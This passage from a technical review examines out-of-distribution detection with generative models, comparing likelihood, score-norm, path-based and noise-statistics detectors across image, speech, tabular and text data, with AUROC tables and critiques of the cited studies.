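| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis (2021) | ImageNet-21k | 0.985 | 0.962 |

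The 2026 values are lower than those from 2021 because these networks were not trained on outside data. A small classifier with a simple score still does far better than every corrected flow. The classifier learns from labels which differences between photographs matter, and a density model has no labels to learn from.

The choice of score has a less consistent effect. CTM improves on the top probability for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but does worse for those trained on CIFAR-100. Scale, another method that Wang and Xiao tested, shows the opposite pattern, with AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.793.

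Pretraining helps even when it uses no labels. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on images alone to classify CIFAR-100. Its Mahalanobis score reached 0.888 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.931 for a transformer pretrained with labels, whose training they stopped early so that the two classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. Both were fine-tuned with CIFAR-100's labels, so neither result measures detection without any labels.

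Pretraining also makes "unfamiliar" a less accurate description of the out-of-distribution classes. ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of animal and vehicle, so the network has already learned about most of the classes it must later flag. Its task is then to detect that a familiar kind of object wasn't in the smaller training set.

Fort and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs. It can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names, without any training on CIFAR. Given only the names of the in-distribution classes, it had an AUROC of 0.892 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and 0.695 with CIFAR-100. Adding the names of the OOD classes raised both values to 0.947, but a detector given these names no longer has to recognise something unforeseen. The same is true of a detector given example OOD images, which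 helped more. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, one image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the vision transformer's AUROC to 0.987, and ten from each class raised it to 0.995.

### How people do on the same task

Fort and colleagues also tested themselves. A program showed 20 random images at a time, each equally likely to come from either CIFAR test set, and the person clicked on every image that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions covered 3,780 images and gave an average AUROC of 0.959. The researchers don't present this as the best a person could do.

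The vision transformer's 0.985 for CIFAR-10 is higher than the human result, but the two numbers measure different things. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and for such answers the AUROC equals the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted and the share of CIFAR-100 images rejected. The human result therefore means that about 96% of decisions were correct. The transformer gives graded scores, so its AUROC also depends on how it orders images within the accepted and rejected groups.

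It is fairer to compare people with the transformer at a fixed threshold. At the threshold where the transformer detects 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, it wrongly flags 6.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, so its average accuracy on the two datasets is 94.1%. People still did better than this, though they only had to remember ten class names. Another threshold might improve the transformer's result slightly.

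Some detection errors come from the datasets. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 photographs that a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 scored as most in-distribution. The first two were a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer", and both animals are classes in CIFAR-100. Next came automobiles and trucks that resembled buses and streetcars. To reach a perfect AUROC, a detector would have to score the fox and the kangaroo as out-of-distribution because of their wrong labels.

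### Whether CIFAR-100 is out-of-distribution without labels

Fort and colleagues define an input as OOD if its class is not among the training classes. That definition suits a classifier, which can't correctly label an input from a class it lacks. A density model for CIFAR-10 is trained without the labels, so it is less clear what is wrong with assigning a pickup truck the same likelihood as a truck.

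One view is that CIFAR-100 isn't a fair test. Serrà and colleagues point out that some of its animals and vehicles overlap with those in CIFAR-10, so the set is not entirely OOD in meaning. The training photographs fit many descriptions, including "ten kinds of animal and vehicle" and "small colour photographs of things", and maximum likelihood training gives the model no information about which one the user has in mind. A density model has to give some probability to photographs it has not seen, and a model trained on many photographs of dogs can reasonably give some to a wolf. The mislabelled fox shows that the process that produced CIFAR-10 sometimes produces an animal from a CIFAR-100 class.

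The opposing view is that images have a distribution whether or not anyone labels them. Li, Wang and colleagues treat the distribution of the unlabelled training images as the in-distribution, and count inputs as OOD if they come from a distribution that differs in meaning, statistics or both. CIFAR-100 is OOD under this definition. People selected the CIFAR-10 photographs by class, and someone who looked through all 50,000 training photographs without their labels would notice no sunflowers, clocks or castles. A good model of that distribution should give such pictures very little density.

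The first view has force for pickup trucks and foxes, but it can't account for an AUROC of 0.52. Suppose that a share f of the CIFAR-100 images were impossible to tell from CIFAR-10 and that the model ranked all the others correctly. The AUROC would be

0.5 · f + 1 · (1 − f) = 1 − f/2

A value of 0.52 would require f = 0.96, and people could not reach 0.959 if 96% of the set were that ambiguous.

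A more modest target is to separate CIFAR-10 from the forty CIFAR-100 classes that show plants, food, household objects, buildings or landscapes, none of which is a subject in CIFAR-10. A detector that ranked those forty classes correctly and ranked the remaining animals, people and vehicles at random would have an AUROC of 0.70. None of the corrected Glow or PixelCNN++ likelihoods in the tables above reaches that level on held-out images.

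## Diffusion and flow-matching models

Most of the earlier experiments used Glow, RealNVP, PixelCNN++ or VAEs. Newer image generators mostly use diffusion or flow matching, which turn noise into an image gradually. These models can also give higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data, but several detectors instead use other measurements taken along the path between an image and noise.

### How the models generate images and compute likelihoods

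A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a network receives images with different amounts of Gaussian noise and estimates the clean versions. The best possible estimate also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images:

score at y = (average clean image given y − y) / σ²

Here y is the noisy image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps while the noise level falls. Some samplers add new noise at each step. Others solve an ordinary differential equation, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

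Flow matching learns such an equation directly. Training draws a noise image z and a real image x, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t) · z + t · x

The network receives x_t and t and is trained to predict the velocity x − z. Lines from many pairs pass near each point, so the network learns their average velocity there, and the paths it produces are generally curved.

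Solving the equation backwards maps an image to a noise image z. Both kinds of model can therefore serve as normalizing flows, with the likelihood

log p(x) = log q(z) − ∫ Tr J(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

where q is the standard Gaussian density and J(t) is the Jacobian of the velocity along the path. Its trace is the rate at which the flow expands volume around the path. The two parts correspond to the latent and volume terms of Glow.

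For example, a velocity of −0.693x halves every number as t goes from 0 to 1, which turns a standard Gaussian into one with standard deviation 0.5. The trace is −0.693 throughout, so the log-density rises by 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The one-step flow f(x) = 2x gave the same result for this Gaussian.

Computing the trace of the Jacobian J exactly would require a separate derivative for each of the 3,072 dimensions. Programs instead estimate it by averaging εᵀJε over random vectors ε, usually fewer than ten. Even so, Bomatter and colleagues needed about six minutes of GPU time for every 1,000 images.

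Unless the learned score is perfect, a sampler that adds random noise gives images a slightly different density than the differential equation does. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, compared estimates of the two densities on 512 images generated by each of two CIFAR-10 models. The correlations were 0.996 and 0.999, so the choice of density should hardly affect how images rank.

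### The same inversion

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) measured how well a diffusion model's evidence lower bound detects unfamiliar images. The table compares their AUROCs with those that Bomatter and colleagues reported for flow matching.

| Trained on | Tested on | Flow matching | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.091 |
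| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.814 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.105 |

The two columns agree closely, and the inversion again occurs in only one direction. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-100 images overlap with those of the training distribution (0.521 for CIFAR-100 with diffusion).

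Correcting for complexity is no more reliable with these models than with Glow. It raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.921 for the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.080 for the one trained on SVHN. For models trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, the corrected AUROC was 0.972 with diffusion but 0.077 with flow matching and PNG, so a good result with one model and compressor is weak evidence of how another combination will perform.

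### Score norms at several noise levels

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so it should be large where the density is low, unless the gradient is also close to zero, as it is at the top of a small isolated bump. A long score vector might therefore mark an unfamiliar image, but this test would miss images at such points.

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) illustrates this in one dimension. Familiar data lie around 10, and a few outliers form a small bump in the density around 50. The score is zero at the top of the bump. Adding noise to the data smooths the density. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 only flattens the bump, but with a standard deviation of 20, the density of the familiar data spreads far enough to create a slope at 50, and the score there points towards the familiar data.

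Strong noise has a disadvantage, because it blurs the difference between familiar data and outliers close to them. Mahmood and colleagues therefore combine ten noise levels:

1. Train one score network on the in-distribution images, with noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.
2. Compute the length of the score vector for each training image at all ten levels, which gives ten numbers per image.
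3. Fit a simple density model to these sets of ten numbers, or store them for a nearest-neighbour search.
4. Flag a test image if its ten numbers are improbable or far from those of every training image.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.955 with a mixture of Gaussians, 0.967 with a small flow and 0.991 with nearest neighbours. For another network, trained on FashionMNIST images, the lowest noise level alone was not enough to separate those images from MNIST digits. Using three noise levels instead of ten also made detection worse in a wider test on CIFAR-10.

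The method also worked on brain scans. Mahmood and colleagues trained it on scans of children aged 9 to 11 and tested it on scans of younger children. The AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds and fell to 0.950 for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like those in the training set.

With the mixture of Gaussians, the method also scored a perfect 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against three collections of ordinary photographs. Other researchers had shrunk these photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, and traces of the resizing may have made them easier to recognise, which could have raised the scores.

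### The rate of change and curvature of the path

DiffPath, a method by Heng and colleagues, sums measurements along the whole path from image to noise. At each step, the network's output gives the path's direction and speed. The output's magnitude measures the rate of change, and the difference between successive outputs approximates the curvature. DiffPath fits a density to the summed measurements of in-distribution training images and flags a test image if its measurements have low density.

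Unlike the methods above, DiffPath doesn't need a new generative model for each in-distribution dataset. With one diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the rate of change gave an AUROC of 0.856 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the curvature gave 0.965.

The theoretical argument for these measurements is limited. Heng and colleagues consider Gaussians with mean a and unit variance, for which both measurements are proportional to the length of a. They conclude that the measurements differ more as two distributions move apart. But Gaussians with means a and −a have identical measurements, however far apart they are.

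This problem also occurs with images. The curvature score could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives, in which each pixel value changes sign on a scale from −1 to 1 (AUROC 0.500). A second version of DiffPath sums the first, second and third powers of the network's outputs and of their changes, which gives six numbers. Odd powers preserve the sign, and this version raised the AUROC to 0.994.

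The next table comes from the comparison by Heng and colleagues, who ran the multiscale score method themselves. The inpainting method, LMD, hides parts of an image, lets a diffusion model fill them in and measures the difference from the original. The last column shows how many times each method runs the network per image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 in, SVHN out | CIFAR-10 in, CelebA out | SVHN in, CIFAR-10 out | CelebA in, CIFAR-10 out | Network runs |
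|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.990 | 0.814 | 1,000 |
| Inpainting (LMD) | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.919 | 0.989 | 10,000 |
| Multiscale score norms | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.910 | 10 |
| DiffPath, ImageNet model | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.943 | 0.807 | 10 |
| DiffPath, CelebA model | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 10 |

Over twelve dataset pairs, the multiscale method averaged 0.945, while DiffPath averaged 0.931 with the CelebA model and 0.850 with the ImageNet model. The CelebA model has an advantage on pairs that include CelebA. In the second column, it was trained on the faces it must detect as out-of-distribution. On the six pairs without CelebA, the CelebA model averaged 0.883 and the ImageNet model 0.857.

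*SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) reduces the computation further. It also uses a single diffusion model trained on varied images, and combines the squared length of the score with the trace of the score's Jacobian. In the simplest case, this takes one run of the network and one additional derivative. One reason to combine the two quantities is that, averaged over samples from a smooth density, the trace equals minus the squared length of that density's score, so they cancel on average for familiar inputs but need not cancel for others.

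### Blur from resizing

The ImageNet model in DiffPath takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to this size blurs them, while shrinking CelebA photographs does not. A detector can then separate the datasets by blur, regardless of what the images show.

To measure the size of this effect, Heng and colleagues shrank the larger images to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, so that both were equally blurry.

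| In-distribution | OOD | Unequal blur | Equal blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |

A detector of faces that had seemed almost perfect was no better than chance. Comparisons among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN didn't change, because their images are all 32 by 32 pixels.

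Shrinking images can also leave traces, because the resizing algorithm affects how sharp the result is. The multiscale method's perfect score for CIFAR-10 against CelebA would be more convincing if several ways of shrinking the faces gave similar results.

### Signal in the Noise

Bomatter and colleagues propose a detector called Signal in the Noise (SITN), which uses a flow-matching model to map an image to noise and then examines the noise. If the model fits its training distribution perfectly, it maps images from that distribution to standard Gaussian noise. The 3,072 values in each noise image are then independent draws from the same Gaussian, so a single image provides a large sample for statistical tests.

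The method has four steps.

The detector maps the test image to noise by solving the flow's differential equation backwards. This takes less compute than calculating the likelihood because it doesn't need the trace.

**2. Test whether the values follow a bell curve.** The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the D values from smallest to largest and compares them with the cumulative distribution Φ of a standard Gaussian:

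A = −D − Σ [(2i − 1)/D] · [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

where zᵢ is the i-th smallest value. A large A means that the values have the wrong average, spread or shape.

**3. Testing whether the values are independent.** A Fourier transform splits the noise image into waves and gives the power of each. The statistic is the standard deviation of these powers divided by their mean. For pure noise this ratio is close to 1, and regular patterns raise it. For example, if 1% of the waves had ten times the usual power, the ratio would be about 1.53.

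The detector combines the two statistics by converting each to a quantile, the share of held-out genuine images with a lower value, and using the larger quantile as its score. An image therefore counts as unfamiliar if either statistic is unusually high.

These tests can detect images that the Gaussian's density misses. The Anderson–Darling test would reject a noise image with one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros, like the point described earlier, because nearly all its values are identical.

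SITN also depends on how real networks arrange their noise images, which the model's density doesn't determine. Rotating the 3,072-dimensional noise space leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so a flow followed by a rotation generates the same images with the same likelihoods. But a rotation could turn the noise image in the last example into one that passes both tests. In real networks, Kirichenko and colleagues saw the outlines of digits in the latent values of RealNVP, and Bomatter and colleagues found checkerboard patterns in the noise images of many house numbers.

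Bomatter and colleagues describe their approach as the opposite of DiffPath, which relies on a diffusion model to turn even unfamiliar images approximately into noise. They attribute the difference to using a deterministic flow, but DiffPath also follows a deterministic equation. The two observations are compatible because Heng and colleagues judged the noise images by eye, seeing traces of the originals in some of them, and statistical tests can detect much fainter traces.

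#### False alarms

The larger of two quantiles isn't itself a quantile. If the two statistics were independent, the larger quantile would exceed 0.95 for 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of genuine images, almost twice the intended 5%. Bomatter and colleagues correct this by computing the two quantiles from half of the held-out images and setting the threshold with the other half.

They also prove a limit on the rate of false alarms. With n held-out images, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

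false alarm rate ≤ α + 4 · √(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

where α is the intended rate. For α = 5%, δ = 5% and the 5,000 held-out images from CIFAR-10, the limit is 19.6%. The proof therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than the intended 5%. In practice, the measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images stayed close to the intended one.

#### Comparison with other scores

The table gives the AUROC of each score with flow matching. The complexity score uses PNG, and WAIC uses five models.

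| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Complexity | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
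| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

SITN has the highest AUROC on five of the six pairs and is 0.003 below likelihood on the other. It also doesn't fail severely on models trained on CelebA, as the complexity score does. Its weakest result is for the CIFAR-10 model tested on faces, where the likelihoods overlap.

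The comparison leaves out the multiscale score method, which did about as well as SITN in the tests by Heng and colleagues. On the same six pairs, in the order of the table, it scored 0.957, 1.000, 0.976, 0.995, 0.910 and 0.996. Small differences mean little because the images were prepared separately for each experiment, but the scores give no reason to prefer SITN for its accuracy.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 images. SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It scored 0.97 at detecting JPEG compression, where likelihood scored 0.45. On images with altered contrast it scored only 0.60, and both typicality and density of states did better.

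#### Plain backgrounds

Some of the images with the highest SITN scores were CIFAR-10 photographs with large areas of constant colour. The flow didn't turn these areas into proper noise, so they remained visible as patches in the noise image, and the Anderson–Darling test flagged them. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's architecture, a U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions.

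This failure qualifies their claim that SITN has no complexity bias. They found no strong relationship between its scores and PNG file size across the CIFAR-10 test set, but a weak overall trend doesn't rule out false alarms on the plainest photographs. The problem is still much smaller than with likelihood. Most of the 150 images with the highest SITN scores were house numbers, whereas the 150 with the lowest likelihoods were all CIFAR-10 photographs.

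### The images with the highest density

Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models. Their sampler generates an image as usual until a chosen amount of noise remains. It then stops adding random noise but continues to follow the score. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce almost exactly the most probable clean image given the noisy one. Real images aren't Gaussian, but the resulting images still had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples in every comparison.

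For models trained on faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, the results depended on when the random noise stopped. Stopping it early gave nearly blank images, stopping it midway gave cartoon-like pictures, and stopping it late gave blurry photographs. The training sets contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling almost never produces such images.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 test photographs of faces by different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across the original and blurred versions, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation of 97%. A high correlation is easier to obtain with images that range from unblurred to extremely blurred than with unaltered photographs alone.

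In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025), Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli measured how much log-density varies among unaltered photographs. They trained a network to output an image's log-density directly. The gradient of this output with respect to the image has to match the score, and its derivative with respect to the noise level has to match a second target, which keeps the densities consistent across noise levels. At the highest noise level the density is nearly Gaussian and therefore known, which fixes the overall scale. The network can compute the log-densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while an ordinary diffusion model takes more than three hours.

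Guth and colleagues found that densities differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ across 50,000 greyscale ImageNet test images of 64 by 64 pixels. That is about 11.4 bits per dimension, more than ten times the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. The photographs with the highest densities showed small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, while those with the lowest were full of texture. Raising the contrast lowered the density, but changing the brightness had little effect.

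Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave nearly the same density to each image, so the ranking doesn't depend on which photographs were in the training set. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both networks could still make the same errors.

The log-densities span about 32,000 nats, which is far too wide a range for the typical set to be a thin shell. Images with dense textures can appear in the dataset despite their very low probability density because they occupy a vastly larger volume.

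Guth and colleagues also estimated the number of directions in which images vary around each photograph. They found fewer such directions around high-density photographs, which is consistent with the geometric account of Kamkari and colleagues. But this implies that Kamkari and colleagues' detector could flag a genuine photograph of a small object on a white background, because such a photograph can have both high density and low dimension.

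Comparing the densities of separate groups of images is also difficult. A score describes only how density changes from one point to the next. If almost no data lie between two groups, small errors in the score between them can add up to a large error in their relative densities. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two bell curves in one dimension. Methods that learned only from changes in position made larger errors as the curves moved apart, even with training at many noise levels. Learning from changes in position and noise level together removed nearly all the error.

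Such errors could distort how a diffusion model ranks photographs against house numbers. They can't be the general cause of the inversion, because it also occurs in Glow and PixelCNN++, which learn their likelihoods without estimating a score.

### Straight paths and mispronounced words

Flow matching trains on straight lines between noise and data, so a familiar input might follow a straighter path to noise than an unfamiliar one. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on speech in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used F5-TTS, a flow-matching text-to-speech model, to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. The unfamiliar part of such a recording is often a single vowel or consonant, so the likelihood of the whole recording would mostly reflect the voice and the background.

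Cao and colleagues' method follows the whole recording to noise but adds up the trace only over the values that belong to one sound, treating the rest of the recording as context. Two other scores measure how straight the path is. One divides the direct distance between the start and end of the path by the path's length, and the other measures the angle between the path so far and the direct line. They calculated each score both on its own and relative to its value under a different context, similar to a likelihood ratio.

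| Score | AUROC on its own | AUROC relative to another context |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Distance from the centre of the Gaussian | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Direct distance divided by path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Angle to the direct line | 0.516 | 0.738 |

Only the relative scores support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the shape of the path is more informative than the likelihood. On their own, both measures of straightness were close to chance and did worse than the likelihood. A detector built on speech recognition reached 0.915, well above all of them.

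The inversion also appeared on a small scale in the recordings. In one child's attempt at the word "cat", a mispronounced vowel received a higher likelihood than a correct one. Random noise in place of the vowel received a low likelihood, as noise does in images.

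## Tabular data, image features and text

Nearly all the experiments so far applied likelihood to raw pixels, so they do not show whether likelihood fails in general or mainly on pixels. An image has many pixels, which all measure the same thing, and each pixel closely resembles its neighbours. Tabular data usually lacks these properties, and flows have given better results on it.

### Plain likelihood on 47 tables

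*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tests flows on the 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection. Anomaly detection is much the same task as OOD detection, except that the unfamiliar inputs are often rare cases such as frauds or faults. The researchers trained each flow on half of the normal rows, then scored the other half together with all the anomalies.

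They used NICE, an early constant-volume flow, which ranks rows only by their distance from the centre of the latent Gaussian. Its average AUROC was 0.8575, higher than the 13 other detectors. The table compares it with the four strongest of those. DRL and ICL are neural networks designed for tables. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, and NeuTraLAD learns from transformed copies of the data.

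| Detector | One setting for all tables | Best setting for each table |
|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| DRL | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| ICL | 0.821 | 0.849 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 0.845 |
| NeuTraLAD | 0.808 | 0.839 |

Both columns somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers chose the settings by their AUROC on the anomalies. The flow's lead over DRL shrinks by about half when each table has its own setting.

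RealNVP, a more flexible flow, did not help and averaged 0.848. The typicality test, which corrects the inversion on SVHN, lowered the average to 0.818, as one would expect if the rows with the highest likelihoods are mostly normal.

### A definition that depends on other detectors

A low AUROC can mean that a dataset is hard for every detector. Kim and colleagues therefore count a dataset as a case of "counterintuitive" likelihood only if it meets two conditions:

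- The share of comparison detectors with a higher AUROC than the flow exceeds β.
- The smallest lead among those detectors exceeds γ.

They tried β values from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ values from 0.3 to 0.6. They consider CIFAR-10 against SVHN a clear case because Glow scores 0.064 while other methods score above 0.9. None of the 47 tables qualifies as a case.

On one of them, the yeast dataset, the AUROC is 0.4652. Yeast doesn't count because only 7 of the 13 other detectors do better, one by just 0.0002. Eight of the 13 also score below 0.5, and the best reaches 0.6315, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the dataset is simply difficult.

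That reasoning is questionable. A detector with no useful information scores about 0.5, so if many detectors score below 0.5, the anomalies may look more ordinary than the normal rows. Likelihood would then share this inversion with other methods. The typicality test supports this reading, because it clearly beat plain likelihood only on the yeast table, by about 8%. The inversion is slight, but the poor results of other detectors don't rule it out.

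A single weak competing score can also determine whether the second condition is met. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, RealNVP's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.07 on SVHN, and the ensemble score WAIC had 0.16. If the comparison included WAIC, the smallest lead over likelihood would be at most 0.09, and the standard example of the failure would no longer count as a failure.

The range of γ also makes the test easy to pass. The largest lead any detector had over the flow on any table was 0.166, so no table could have reached a threshold of 0.3. Kim and colleagues also lowered γ to 0.002 without finding a case, but even at that value, one detector that scores close to the flow can rule out a dataset.

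Their main finding doesn't depend on the definition. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on one tabular dataset and below 0.6 on five, but it was never close to the 0.06 that flows score on SVHN.

### Fewer dimensions and weaker correlations

The first of Kim and colleagues' two explanations is that most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. They extend Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula, which splits the gap in average log-likelihood into divergence and entropy terms. If the features are independent and the anomalies' entropy is low enough to cause an inversion, its possible size grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

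In the earlier example of two Gaussians, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8 and a perfect model, the AUROC is 0.39 in two dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.01 in a hundred. The inversion is already present in two dimensions and becomes more severe as the number of dimensions grows.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they reduced each image to a smaller number of nearly independent components and trained RealNVP on those.

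| Trained on | Tested on | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

Using fewer components brings every AUROC closer to 0.5, but none crosses it. Low dimension can therefore explain why an inversion on a table would be mild, but not why 46 of the 47 tables have the right order. The flow also scored 0.875 on the widest table, InternetAds, which has 1,555 features, so high dimension doesn't guarantee failure.

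The type of anomaly may matter more. Frauds and faults often have extreme or unusual values, so they may be more scattered than normal rows. Likelihood also detects outliers in images when they are more scattered than the training data, as when a model trained on SVHN scores CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the type of anomaly may contribute and that the entropies of real tables are unknown.

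Their second explanation is that the features in a table are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. They measure this by dividing the data's intrinsic dimension by the number of features, which gives a small ratio when correlations are strong. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but 0.417 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.810 for a table of waveforms.

This fits the finding of Kirichenko and colleagues that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, which also works on images of house numbers. A table with columns for age, price and blood pressure has no similar general rule for predicting one value from those next to it.

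The evidence within the tables is weaker. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. Unless that share is clearly smaller among the other 19 tables, it does not show that a low ratio harms the flow's performance. Kim and colleagues also warn that their findings may not extend to genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features.

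### Likelihood of extracted features

Training on image features instead of pixels tests more directly whether pixels are the problem, because the images stay the same. Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 1,792 numbers, and trained RealNVP on those. They also trained RealNVP on two tables from particle physics, HEPMASS and MINIBOONE, with either the background events or the signal events as the in-distribution data.

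Each row of the next table has two AUROCs, one from training on each member of the pair. As with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they would add up to 1 if the training set made no difference.

| Data | Trained on the first | Trained on the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN, pixels | 0.060 | 0.984 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN, features | 0.733 | 1.000 | 1.733 |
| HEPMASS, background and signal | 0.838 | 0.707 | 1.545 |
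| MINIBOONE, background and signal | 0.727 | 0.876 | 1.603 |

The choice of training set hardly affects which dataset in a pair gets higher likelihood when models are trained on pixels, but with image features and tabular data, whichever dataset the model was trained on gets higher likelihood. With CelebA as the training or test set, every AUROC on features was at least 0.999. The improvement can't come mainly from having fewer dimensions, since the features have 1,792, more than half of the 3,072 in the pixel data.

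The pretrained network learned from labelled photographs to keep what distinguishes one kind of object from another and to discard much of the fine texture that dominates a pixel likelihood. The flow then only has to learn which combinations of these features are common in its training set. The information about which differences matter comes from outside the in-distribution data, as it does in Kim and Yoon's method for adding noise, where similarity to the training images accounted for nearly all of the method's effect.

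Density estimates that use a feature network can still favor simple images. Plain images ranked highest when Lu and colleagues used I-JEPA, but their estimate includes a volume term for the mapping from pixels to features. The flow on EfficientNet features omits this term and measures density only in feature space.

Kim and colleagues also tested flows on ten ADBench sets of image and text features. This task is harder because the normal and anomalous items come from the same collection. In SVHN, for example, one digit is normal and the others are anomalies. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, the negative reviews are the anomalies.

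| Features of | Flow likelihood | Best of six other deep detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| MVTecAD (industrial products) | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| MNIST-C (corrupted digits) | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| AG News | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDB | 0.501 | 0.540 |

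The tenth set, Yelp reviews, falls between AG News and 20 Newsgroups. Every detector stays close to chance on SVHN and IMDB, so their features probably contain little of the information needed. Training a network to recognise objects does not require it to separate a 3 from an 8, and a general text network may encode a review's subject more clearly than whether the writer liked the film.

Correlation between features doesn't explain these differences. The intrinsic dimensions of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN features were 23 and 18 out of 512, yet the AUROCs were 0.953 and 0.584.

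### Short and repetitive text

A language model scores text much as PixelCNN scores an image, by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens (words or parts of words). No probability exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the likelihood. Images in a benchmark all have the same size, but texts differ greatly in length.

Suppose a model needs 4 bits per token for posts from a discussion group and 10 for sentences from film reviews. A 300-token post then takes 1,200 bits, and a 20-token sentence takes 200. The sentence's likelihood is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the post, although the model predicts its tokens much less well.

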